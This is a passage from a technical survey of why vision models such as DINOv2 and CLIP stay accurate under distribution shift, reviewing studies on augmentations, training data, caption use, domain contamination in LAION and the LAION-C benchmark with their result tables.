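The comparison includes the original DINO among contrastive methods, although DINO uses no negative pairs. Its successors DINOv2 and DINOv3 are also not contrastive in the strict sense. They learn by self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output for a different view of the same photograph. The loss updates only the student, while the teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's and so change slowly. This asymmetry helps prevent collapse without negative pairs.

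DINOv2 uses two large crops and eight small ones from each photograph. It also hides some patches from the student, which must predict the teacher's representations of them from the rest of the image. DINOv3 uses the same basic method at a larger scale.

*You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) used DINOv2 to test whether this kind of training still needs hand-designed augmentations. One version applied the same colour changes and blur to all views of a photograph, which still added variety to the training data but no longer taught the network to ignore those changes. Other versions used only crops, with or without random resizing. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet for a large vision transformer pre-trained on 142 million images.

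| Augmentation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full set, different for each view | 84.4 |
| Full set, the same for all views | 84.0 |
| Crops with random resizing | 83.5 |
| Crops only | 83.4 |

With ImageNet's roughly one million images, sharing the augmentations across views lowered the score by 1.3 points instead of 0.4, and removing them lowered it considerably more. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mostly by adding variety, which matters less when the dataset is large. Earlier work had found that SimCLR lost 27.6 points when it used only resized crops on ImageNet. DINOv2 lost 29.1 points under the same restriction when trained with settings meant for larger datasets, so part of the apparent need for augmentation came from poor tuning.

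Training with only crops, without the colour changes and blur, made the network better at some tasks and worse at others. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 85.1% on road signs but fell from 80.1% to 76.9% on logos. All these tests used linear probes trained on labelled images from the target task. They show that the representations are useful, but not that a classifier would remain accurate under blur or noise absent from its training.

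### From rendered objects to photographs

*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) compared 31 pre-trained models on a different kind of shift, from computer renderings to photographs. Each of the 125 objects had 162 templates, which are views rendered from known angles. The test ranks an object's templates by how similar their features are to those of a new picture of the object. With a good model, the top templates have nearly the same orientation as the picture.

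The score, nDCG, gives each template a relevance of 1 minus its angular error divided by 180 degrees, so an error of 45 degrees gives 0.75. It sums the relevance of the top five templates, weighting higher positions more, and divides the result by the same sum for the ideal ranking. The table shows the average scores when the new picture was another rendering and when it was a photograph.

| Model family | Rendering | Photograph | Relative drop (%) |
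|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.736 | 21.0 |
| MAE (reconstructs hidden patches) | 0.925 | 0.713 | 23.0 |
| DINOv3 | 0.912 | 0.692 | 24.1 |
| CLIP | 0.904 | 0.634 | 29.8 |
| DINO, original version | 0.918 | 0.626 | 31.8 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.841 | 0.571 | 32.1 |
| DeiT III (supervised) | 0.879 | 0.524 | 40.4 |

DINOv2's features thus preserve orientation better than CLIP's when pictures change from renderings to photographs. But training without labels doesn't guarantee this, since the original DINO did about as badly as the supervised transformer. The ranking also depends on the measure. When Yeasmin and colleagues used the average rank of the correct templates, MAE dropped less than DINOv2.

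A classifier should usually give the same answer whichever way an object faces, so a representation that ignored orientation completely would be ideal for it but would fail this test. The scores therefore don't measure robust classification, and the low scores of the supervised models may partly reflect such invariance. The families also differ in training data, computation and augmentation, so the results can't show that the training objective caused the differences. Model size alone doesn't explain them either. When Yeasmin and colleagues used each model's best layer instead of its last, a DINOv3 model with 21 million parameters scored 0.777 on photographs, about the same as a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion (0.771).

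## CLIP and the search for the cause of its robustness

CLIP learns to match an image with the text that accompanied it on the web, whereas SimCLR matches two views of the same image. CLIP needs no labelled images, and it can learn from captions that a drawing and a photograph both show a dog. OpenAI trained the first CLIP models on 400 million image-text pairs.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

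CLIP has an image encoder, which is a ResNet or a vision transformer, and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, and the two kinds of vector have the same length. In each training step the program takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every caption. Write $u_i$ for the vector of image i, $v_j$ for the vector of caption j, and sim for the cosine similarity. The loss for image i is

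$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\text{sim}(u_i, v_j)/\tau)}$$

CLIP's training uses the InfoNCE loss again, with captions in place of second views. It averages the loss for matching each image to its caption with the loss for matching each caption to its image. In *CLIP*, OpenAI's 2021 announcement of the model, the model had to pick each image's caption from 32,768 candidates. OpenAI first tried training a network to generate the captions, but contrastive training reached a given zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet 4 to 10 times more efficiently.

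To tell dogs from cats, a user encodes the sentences "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the one whose vector is closer to the image's. If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25 and the temperature τ is 0.01, the probability of "dog" is e^30/(e^30 + e^25), or 99.3%. The sentence vectors act as the weights of a linear classifier, so a new list of class names gives a new classifier without further training.

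### How much of the gap CLIP closed

OpenAI compared its best CLIP model, a large vision transformer, with a ResNet-101 that was trained on ImageNet's labels and had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP, zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 |
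| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 |

OpenAI calls the difference between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted images the robustness gap, and states that CLIP closed up to 75% of it. The reduction looks even larger in the table because ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet contain fewer classes than ImageNet, which makes classification easier. CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R doesn't show that it classifies renditions better than photographs, since an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classifies about 92% of photographs in the same classes. The comparison is fairer on the two test sets with all 1,000 classes. CLIP lost 6.1 points on ImageNetV2, about half of ResNet-101's 11.9, and 16.0 points on sketches, about a third of ResNet-101's 51.0.

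The architectural differences in this comparison don't explain the result. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compares models with the same medium-sized transformer design. OpenAI's CLIP model scored 68% on ImageNet and averaged 60% on the five shifted sets, while a supervised model scored 80% on ImageNet and averaged 41% on the shifted sets.

High effective robustness doesn't always mean higher accuracy on shifted images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that a smaller CLIP model with 63.4% accuracy on ImageNet beat a ResNet-101 by 29 points on renditions and 15 on sketches, but was nearly 10 points worse on ImageNetV2.

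CLIP's advantage is also much weaker on synthetic shifts. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) measured how much of its ImageNet accuracy each model kept under shift. A large CLIP model kept 94% on natural shifts but only 68% on synthetic ones. An EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images without captions, kept 81% on natural shifts and 82% on synthetic ones.

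OpenAI suggested that ordinary models "cheat" by learning whatever helps on the benchmark, like a student who studies only past exam papers. To test this, it trained a linear probe on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets did not improve. This suggests that some of what a model learns from ImageNet helps only on ImageNet. The result doesn't explain why CLIP's features were robust before the probe was trained.

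### Five possible causes

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet model in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tried to separate five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of image in it, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

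They ruled out dataset size because training on random subsets had not changed effective robustness in experiments by Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues, although those experiments used datasets far smaller than CLIP's.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. They built ImageNet-Captions by recovering the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images that came from Flickr. The text includes the class name for 94% of the images. They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 on the captions, and the same image network on the labels alone. The table also includes networks trained on part of the labelled data, because comparing robustness requires models of similar ordinary accuracy.

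| Training | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Sketches (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The caption-trained model was slightly less accurate on ImageNetV2, renditions and sketches than the trend among label-trained networks predicts for its ImageNet accuracy, and about 2 points more accurate on ObjectNet. It had none of the large gains of OpenAI's models. Using OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on all 400 million captions, and keeping it fixed raised ImageNet accuracy to 38.3% but added no effective robustness.

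The next experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images that did produce a robust CLIP model. Fang and colleagues took a vision transformer pre-trained with SimCLR on the images alone. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.7 million images that matched exactly one class. They discarded the rest of the text and fine-tuned the network on the resulting labels. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness. The captions still supplied the labels, but the method needed no language model and used only 11% of the image-caption pairs for fine-tuning.

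Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred tests of text prompts on a trained CLIP model, changing the class names and the sentences around them, and sometimes surrounding the names with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Random guessing has the same effect. If a model scores 60% on ordinary images and 50% on shifted ones, replacing half of its answers with guesses among 1,000 classes lowers the scores to about 30% and 25%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 5.

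The contrastive loss was the remaining candidate, but models pre-trained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SwAV and similar methods showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help indirectly by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

The experiments on identical images are strong evidence against a large direct effect of ordinary captions. But ruling out causes one at a time works best if each acts separately, and captions might matter only when they accompany varied images. The study also shows that YFCC's images produce more robust models than ImageNet's, but it does not measure which properties of the images are responsible. One possible explanation is domain contamination, since web collections contain sketches and paintings.

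### Mixing sources and training with fewer images

In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues tested whether combining data sources makes CLIP more robust, using models trained on six public collections of captioned images. Different collections were best for different distribution shifts. Combining them did not necessarily help, and tended to dilute the robustness gained from the best single source. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2023) breaks accuracy down by factors such as pose and background. Among larger models, it also finds separate trends for those trained on OpenAI's data and those trained on LAION's.

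In their 2022 survey of more than 200 models, Feuer and colleagues found only three that scored at least 75% on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under natural shifts. All three were trained with captions, used at least 400 million images and had a large network. Because these features occurred together, the survey could not show which were necessary.

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) therefore ran controlled experiments on 100 ImageNet classes. They built JANuS, a dataset with both labels and captions, from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on labels. The last column gives the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, limited to the matching classes.

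| Training images | Approximate number | Ordinary test (%) | Shifted tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| ImageNet and OpenImages, 100 classes | 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| JANuS with more from YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| ImageNet's larger version, then ImageNet | 12 million | 93.9 | 53.8 |

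The network trained on 2.4 million images was about as accurate and robust on these classes as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million. With equal numbers of training images, networks trained on JANuS scored 15 points higher on the shifted tests than those trained on ImageNet, despite lower ordinary accuracy. JANuS has about ten times as many images per class, but that alone should have raised ordinary accuracy too, so the kind of image probably mattered.

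The result doesn't show that 2.4 million images can replace 400 million in general. The ResNet-50 only had to learn 100 classes known in advance, while CLIP had to learn everything its captions mentioned. LAION had used a CLIP model to filter its images, so the smaller dataset benefited indirectly from the larger one. Feuer and colleagues reported the highest average each network reached on the shifted tests at any point in training, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

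Feuer and colleagues found that a mixture did better than ImageNet alone, which need not conflict with the findings of Nguyen and colleagues. Feuer and colleagues measured accuracy on shifted images, which can rise simply because a model has more data, while Nguyen and colleagues measured how robust a model was given its accuracy on unshifted images.

Feuer and colleagues found that training networks on captions instead of labels never made them more robust. The two methods were about equal on small datasets, and labels were better from roughly 480,000 images upwards. Networks trained on captions also learned some distinctions much better than others: a CLIP model trained on 15 million YFCC pairs scored 74.1% on 100 varied classes but only 8.6% on 100 dog breeds.

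### The case for captions

The captions in these experiments were often uninformative. In ImageNet-Captions, a picture of a rocking chair is titled "SILENT ROCKER", and its description includes a joke about somebody's mother. When Fang and colleagues replaced the original text with "a photo of a" followed by the class name, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 50.5%. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about captions that describe a picture well.

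*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical account of two ways such captions could help, which the earlier example of turtles and tortoises can illustrate. With labels, every photograph of a tortoise has the same target, so a network can stop learning once it can identify tortoises by the dry background. With captions, it also has to tell tortoise pictures apart, for example by the pattern on the shell, which encourages it to learn features that vary within the class. Captions can also help across classes. If captions of ducks, boats and turtles all mention water, the network can learn water as a separate feature instead of treating it as part of a sea turtle, which makes it more likely to recognise a tortoise in a pond.

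The theory relies on simplified data, although Xue and colleagues supported it with experiments on synthetic data and on CLIP models trained on public captions. It predicts that richer captions should improve robustness because they mention more of what varies between images. Earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues is consistent with this prediction. According to Feuer and colleagues' summary of that work, training on captions produced more robust models than SimCLR when the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent.

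In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024), Wen, Zhao and colleagues studied why CLIP copes better than supervised training with the imbalance of web collections, which contain many pictures of some things and very few of others. They attribute part of the advantage to the contrastive task. The model compares each image only with the captions in its batch, so common classes are not among the alternatives at every step and dominate training less. More descriptive captions and a wider range of concepts also helped.

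Class imbalance had a large effect in the YFCC experiment, where the most common class had 280,351 images and the rarest had one. In an earlier version, the network reached 15.0% on ImageNet when Fang and colleagues drew training images at random, and 32.1% when they drew equally from each class. The label-based method thus needed a correction for imbalance to come close to CLIP. The findings of Wen and colleagues support a benefit from contrastive caption training, but they concern imbalance rather than distribution shift, so they don't show that this training caused CLIP's results on sketches or ObjectNet.

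### Which test counts as in-distribution

Comparisons of effective robustness usually use ImageNet as the in-distribution test, but ImageNet is in-distribution for models trained on it and not for CLIP. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) raised this objection and showed that CLIP's advantage depends on which test is used to measure the reference accuracy.

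An invented example shows how. The web test contains images like those in CLIP's training data, with ImageNet's class labels.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Web test (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet model | 60 | 45 | 25 |
| Better ImageNet model | 75 | 60 | 40 |
| CLIP model | 60 | 60 | 40 |

The CLIP model classifies 40% of sketches correctly, but its effective robustness depends on which test is the reference. If the reference is ImageNet, a model with 60% accuracy would be expected to score 25% on sketches, so the CLIP model has an effective robustness of 15 points. If the reference is the web test, a model with 60% accuracy would be expected to score 40% on sketches, so the CLIP model's effective robustness is zero.

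Shi and colleagues propose using both tests at once. In place of a curve, the baseline becomes a function of two accuracies:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f),\, \text{acc}_{\text{web}}(f)\big)$$

Under this measure, most of the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models disappeared. They are still more accurate on many shifted images than ImageNet models with equal ImageNet accuracy, which is what matters to users. But their accuracy on images like those in their training data largely predicts this advantage, so it no longer looks like a special ability to handle unfamiliar data.

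The objection does not affect the ImageNet-Captions experiment, because the networks compared there were trained on the same kind of image. It does affect comparisons between models trained on YFCC and models trained on ImageNet. In those comparisons, it is still consistent with the conclusion that the images mattered most, but it makes it doubtful that the gain should be called "robustness".

### Curation and volume in later CLIP models

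Later CLIP models were trained on up to several billion image-text pairs, selected in different ways. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on colour changes, overlaid patterns, replaced backgrounds, corruptions and renditions. Although the title refers to adversarial robustness, the study did not compute perturbations against particular models. It measured the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change, so lower is better. For ImageNet-R, which has no unaltered originals, it estimated this share from the relative drop in accuracy.

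Four of the models were large CLIP transformers of the same size. MetaCLIP selects image-caption pairs by matching captions to a list of concepts, DFN uses a trained network to filter out poor pairs, and EVA02 combines images from two web collections.

| Model | Training pairs | All tests (%) | Strongest circle pattern (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-C, severity 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 27.1 | 83.0 | 9.5 | 51.6 |
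| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 24.3 | 77.3 | 8.3 | 45.5 |
| DFN | 2 billion | 24.0 | 87.7 | 9.0 | 41.6 |
| EVA02 | 2 billion | 18.5 | 69.8 | 6.3 | 29.6 |

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful selection of training data matters more than volume. MetaCLIP's failure rate still fell by 2.8 points when its training set grew about sixfold. EVA02 did much better with fewer pairs than the full MetaCLIP set, but its image encoder also has a modified transformer design and starts from weights pre-trained to reconstruct the features of hidden patches. DFN is a better test of selection, and it only matched the full MetaCLIP model overall, with 500 million fewer pairs. It handled corruptions better but the strongest circle patterns worse, perhaps because its filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

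Across all 36 models, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower. But larger datasets are usually used to train larger models, and when Zimmerli and colleagues accounted for model size, the difference fell to 0.5 points, compared with 12.5 for a tenfold increase in parameters. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, and was trained on only 142 million selected images. It also had more than twice as many parameters as the four CLIP models, and its classifier was trained on ImageNet's labels, while the CLIP models were used zero-shot.

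## CLIP without renditions in its training data, and tests unlike web images

LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, contains sketches, cartoons and paintings as well as photographs. CLIP's high scores on sketches and other renditions may therefore come from domain contamination. Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to its training images but did not identify which property of the images mattered. Other researchers have since removed particular images from the training set and retrained CLIP from scratch.

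### Removing near-duplicates of the test images

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* measures how similar two images are by the cosine between their representations in an existing CLIP model. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M classified 35% of sketches correctly when the training set contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate.

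The researchers then made LAION as dissimilar to the test images as ImageNet is. For each test image t, they removed every LAION image x that was closer to t than any ImageNet training image z:

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

Suppose the ImageNet photograph most similar to a test sketch of a teapot has a similarity of 0.6. A LAION sketch of a teapot with a similarity of 0.9 to the test sketch must be removed, while a LAION sketch of a kettle with a similarity of 0.55 can stay.

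They started from a version of LAION with 200 million images, with duplicates within the collection already removed, and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions. The table shows the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models trained on the remaining images.

| Removed images similar to | Number removed | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
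| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Six test sets together | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

An ordinary ImageNet model with 68% accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to classify about 14% of the sketches correctly. CLIP's lead was therefore about 36 points, and removing the most similar images from its training data lowered its accuracy by only 5 points. Few training images were similar enough to those in ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet to be removed, and accuracy on these test sets hardly changed.

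This rules out near-duplicates as the main explanation, but not domain contamination. The procedure removed sketches that closely matched a test sketch, but the model could still learn what sketches look like from the many that remained.

### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed renditions as a category. One of them sorted 19,000 random LAION images by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, using texture as the criterion. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as photographs, even if they were high-quality computer renderings, and images with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Ambiguous cases included tattoos on visible skin and photographs with prominent drawings in them. Two more people relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote matched the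 original label for 93% of them.

The team used these labels to train two classifiers, one for photographs and one for renditions, to sort the rest of the collection. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the images it selected from a validation set were correct. At these strict thresholds, the classifiers missed more than half of the true photographs and renditions. Of the 200 million images, 57 million were classified as photographs (LAION-Natural) and 16 million as renditions (LAION-Rendition). Some renditions may remain in LAION-Natural, but they would raise a model's accuracy on renditions, so they can't explain a low score.

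The earlier experiment had removed images similar to any of the six test sets, but the classifiers showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images, about 12 million, were renditions. These were roughly three quarters of the clear renditions in the original collection.

The test sets also needed cleaning. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images checked by hand, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. The strict classifiers kept 15,847 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cleaned 12 test sets in this way. Six of them came from DomainNet, which contains photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and doodles in 345 classes.

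They then trained the same small CLIP transformer on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Photographs, original tests | Renditions, original tests | Photographs, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
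| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 36.92 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random images from LAION | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on renditions was less than half of what it reached when trained on random web images, although its accuracy on photographs was slightly higher. The second row is the best evidence that the missing renditions caused the low accuracy, because the only change was to replace some photographs with renditions. Accuracy on renditions more than doubled, and accuracy on photographs fell by less than a point.

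The random set did nearly as well as the set with 13 million renditions, although it contained only an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions. The ambiguous images may account for this, since a photograph of a hand drawing an aeroplane includes both kinds of image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also did not control which objects appeared in each set, so differences in those objects may have contributed.

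The ratio of a photograph-trained model's performance to that of a model trained on random images hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 to 57 million images, staying around 0.4 for most rendition tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore expect the same pattern in larger models, though OpenAI's CLIP was trained on seven times as many images as their largest set contained.

Their results don't attribute all of CLIP's robustness to contamination. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. It also transferred to renditions to some extent, scoring better than random guessing, which would get below 1%. But its effective robustness on renditions was much closer to that of ResNets trained on ImageNet.

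A model trained on many photographs also needs fewer training renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The paper gives the best ratio of renditions to photographs as 1:3 to 1:1 in the text but 1:1 to 3:1 in a caption, and an equal mix falls within both ranges.

### Adding other kinds of image

Removing every rendition also prevents a model from learning that one object can appear in several styles. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether training on varied styles prepares CLIP for a style missing from its training data, in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They combined ImageNet-Captions and other photographs with renditions from DomainNet, keeping the training set's total size roughly constant for each tested style.

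The test images showed 15 kinds of object, including bananas, lions and tractors, and the models had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. CLIP and the networks trained on labels all used a ResNet-50 as their image encoder.

| Training | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
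| CLIP, photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| CLIP, all styles except the tested one | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| CLIP, also the tested style, but only other objects | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| CLIP, also the tested objects in the tested style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |
| Labels, photographs only | 17.6 | 10.9 | 32.6 | 0.7 | 15.0 |
| Labels, all styles except the tested one | 30.8 | 14.5 | 35.7 | 10.1 | 27.4 |

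Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points, even with no DomainNet sketches in the training data. Clip art and paintings accounted for most of the gain, while infographics and doodles helped little or slightly reduced accuracy. The gain closed less than half of the gap to the model trained on sketches of the tested objects. When Kempf and colleagues gradually added such sketches, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to their number, so a few examples were not enough.

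Surprisingly, training on sketches of other objects did not help. Accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 30.1% for the model trained without sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches with the 330 classes it had seen sketched, and so favored those classes when shown a sketch. When they replaced these training sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

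This could explain the result of the experiment with near-duplicates. The pruned LAION collection still contained many sketches, and CLIP may have combined what it learned from them with what it learned about the tested objects from photographs. Kempf and colleagues suggest this explanation but note that other factors could be involved.

They also state that CLIP consistently did better than networks trained on labels, and suggest that richer captions were the reason. The accuracies only partly support the claim of a consistent lead. When training used photographs alone, CLIP led on all five styles, by at most 4.5 points. When it used every style except the tested one, CLIP led only on sketches and trailed on the other four. CLIP's advantage was clearest when training included other objects in the tested style. It then led by 2.6 points on clip art and about 6 on paintings and sketches. CLIP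 thus seems less biased towards the classes that appeared in that style during training. It is uncertain whether rich captions explain this, because the DomainNet images had only formulaic ones, such as "a sketch of a dog".

### Why doodles defeated CLIP

CLIP's accuracy on doodles was at most 4.8% for objects it had not seen as doodles in training, compared with 51.5% when it had. A model trained on doodles of the other 330 classes classified 50.7% of new doodles of those classes correctly, so the drawings were recognizable and the model had learned to recognize doodles, but only of objects it had seen as doodles.

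Half the captions named the image's style, and Kempf and colleagues first suspected that this encouraged the model to keep doodles apart from other images. Removing the style from every caption moved the final representations of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell from 1.7% to 0.7%.

For each class and style, they then identified the neurons that most influenced the network's answer and the strongest connections leading to them, which together they call a circuit. They scored the similarity of circuits for the same object in different styles from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical structure. Doodles averaged 0.218, infographics 0.246 and the other styles between 0.266 and 0.281. The representations in the intermediate layers also separated doodles from the other styles.

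Kempf and colleagues' explanation is that a network can transfer knowledge between styles only if it processes them with shared features. If a photograph and a sketch of a lion activate the same mane detector, then learning about lions from photographs also helps with sketches. If doodles have their own detectors, the network has to learn each object again. CLIP transferred worst on the two styles with the lowest circuit similarity, which fits this explanation. But they did not experimentally change how much the styles share features, so low similarity could be another result of whatever makes doodles hard rather than the cause of the failure.

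The experiments were small. When Kempf and colleagues used a larger base collection of 12 million web images, CLIP reached 48.3% on sketches without any added styles and 51.2% with them. They think the gain was small partly because the web collection already contained some renditions, and partly because DomainNet's images made up a smaller share of the larger training set.

### Why blur is no longer new

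The same problem affects tests that use synthetic corruptions. When Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C, researchers could treat blur, noise and compression as unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet, but web collections contain photographs that are out of focus, grainy, taken in fog or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A web-trained model that does well on ImageNet-C may therefore have seen similar images many times in training.

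These corruptions are still hard for CLIP, even though they are familiar. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that adjusts CLIP while it classifies unlabelled test images. The method reached 36.08% on ImageNet-C, 11.56 points above unadjusted CLIP, so unadjusted CLIP scored about 24.5%. Larger models fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels do much better, and many of those in the LAION-C study exceeded 60%.

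LAION-C follows the same idea as ImageNet-C-bar, which tested augmentations on unfamiliar corruptions, but aims to be unfamiliar even to models trained on the web. Li and colleagues applied six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet test photographs in 16 broad categories such as dogs, boats and chairs:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour.
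- Vertical lines redraws the image in short coloured strokes.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much brighter or darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.

To check that the distorted images still contained enough information, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP transformer on training images with the same distortions. Its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%, so most of the images were still recognisable in principle.

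### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Each person saw 600 images. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the person then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The practice images had different distortions, so that nobody could train for the test. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G and EVA-02 are large vision transformers that learned partly by reconstructing the features of hidden patches.

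| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA-02 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Average | 67.5 | 66.8 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

The best models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and beat them by a wide margin on the other three. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. *Back to Source* (2026) used the same six distortions to test methods that adapt a model during use as conditions change.

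Most of the models had an advantage over the participants because they had trained on ImageNet photographs, which come from the same source as the test images. They could have learned which backgrounds usually accompany which objects. At the highest strength, the stickers covered about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues think that models which still answered correctly were probably relying on the visible background, a spurious feature that happens to raise accuracy in this test.

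Models and people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this by error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

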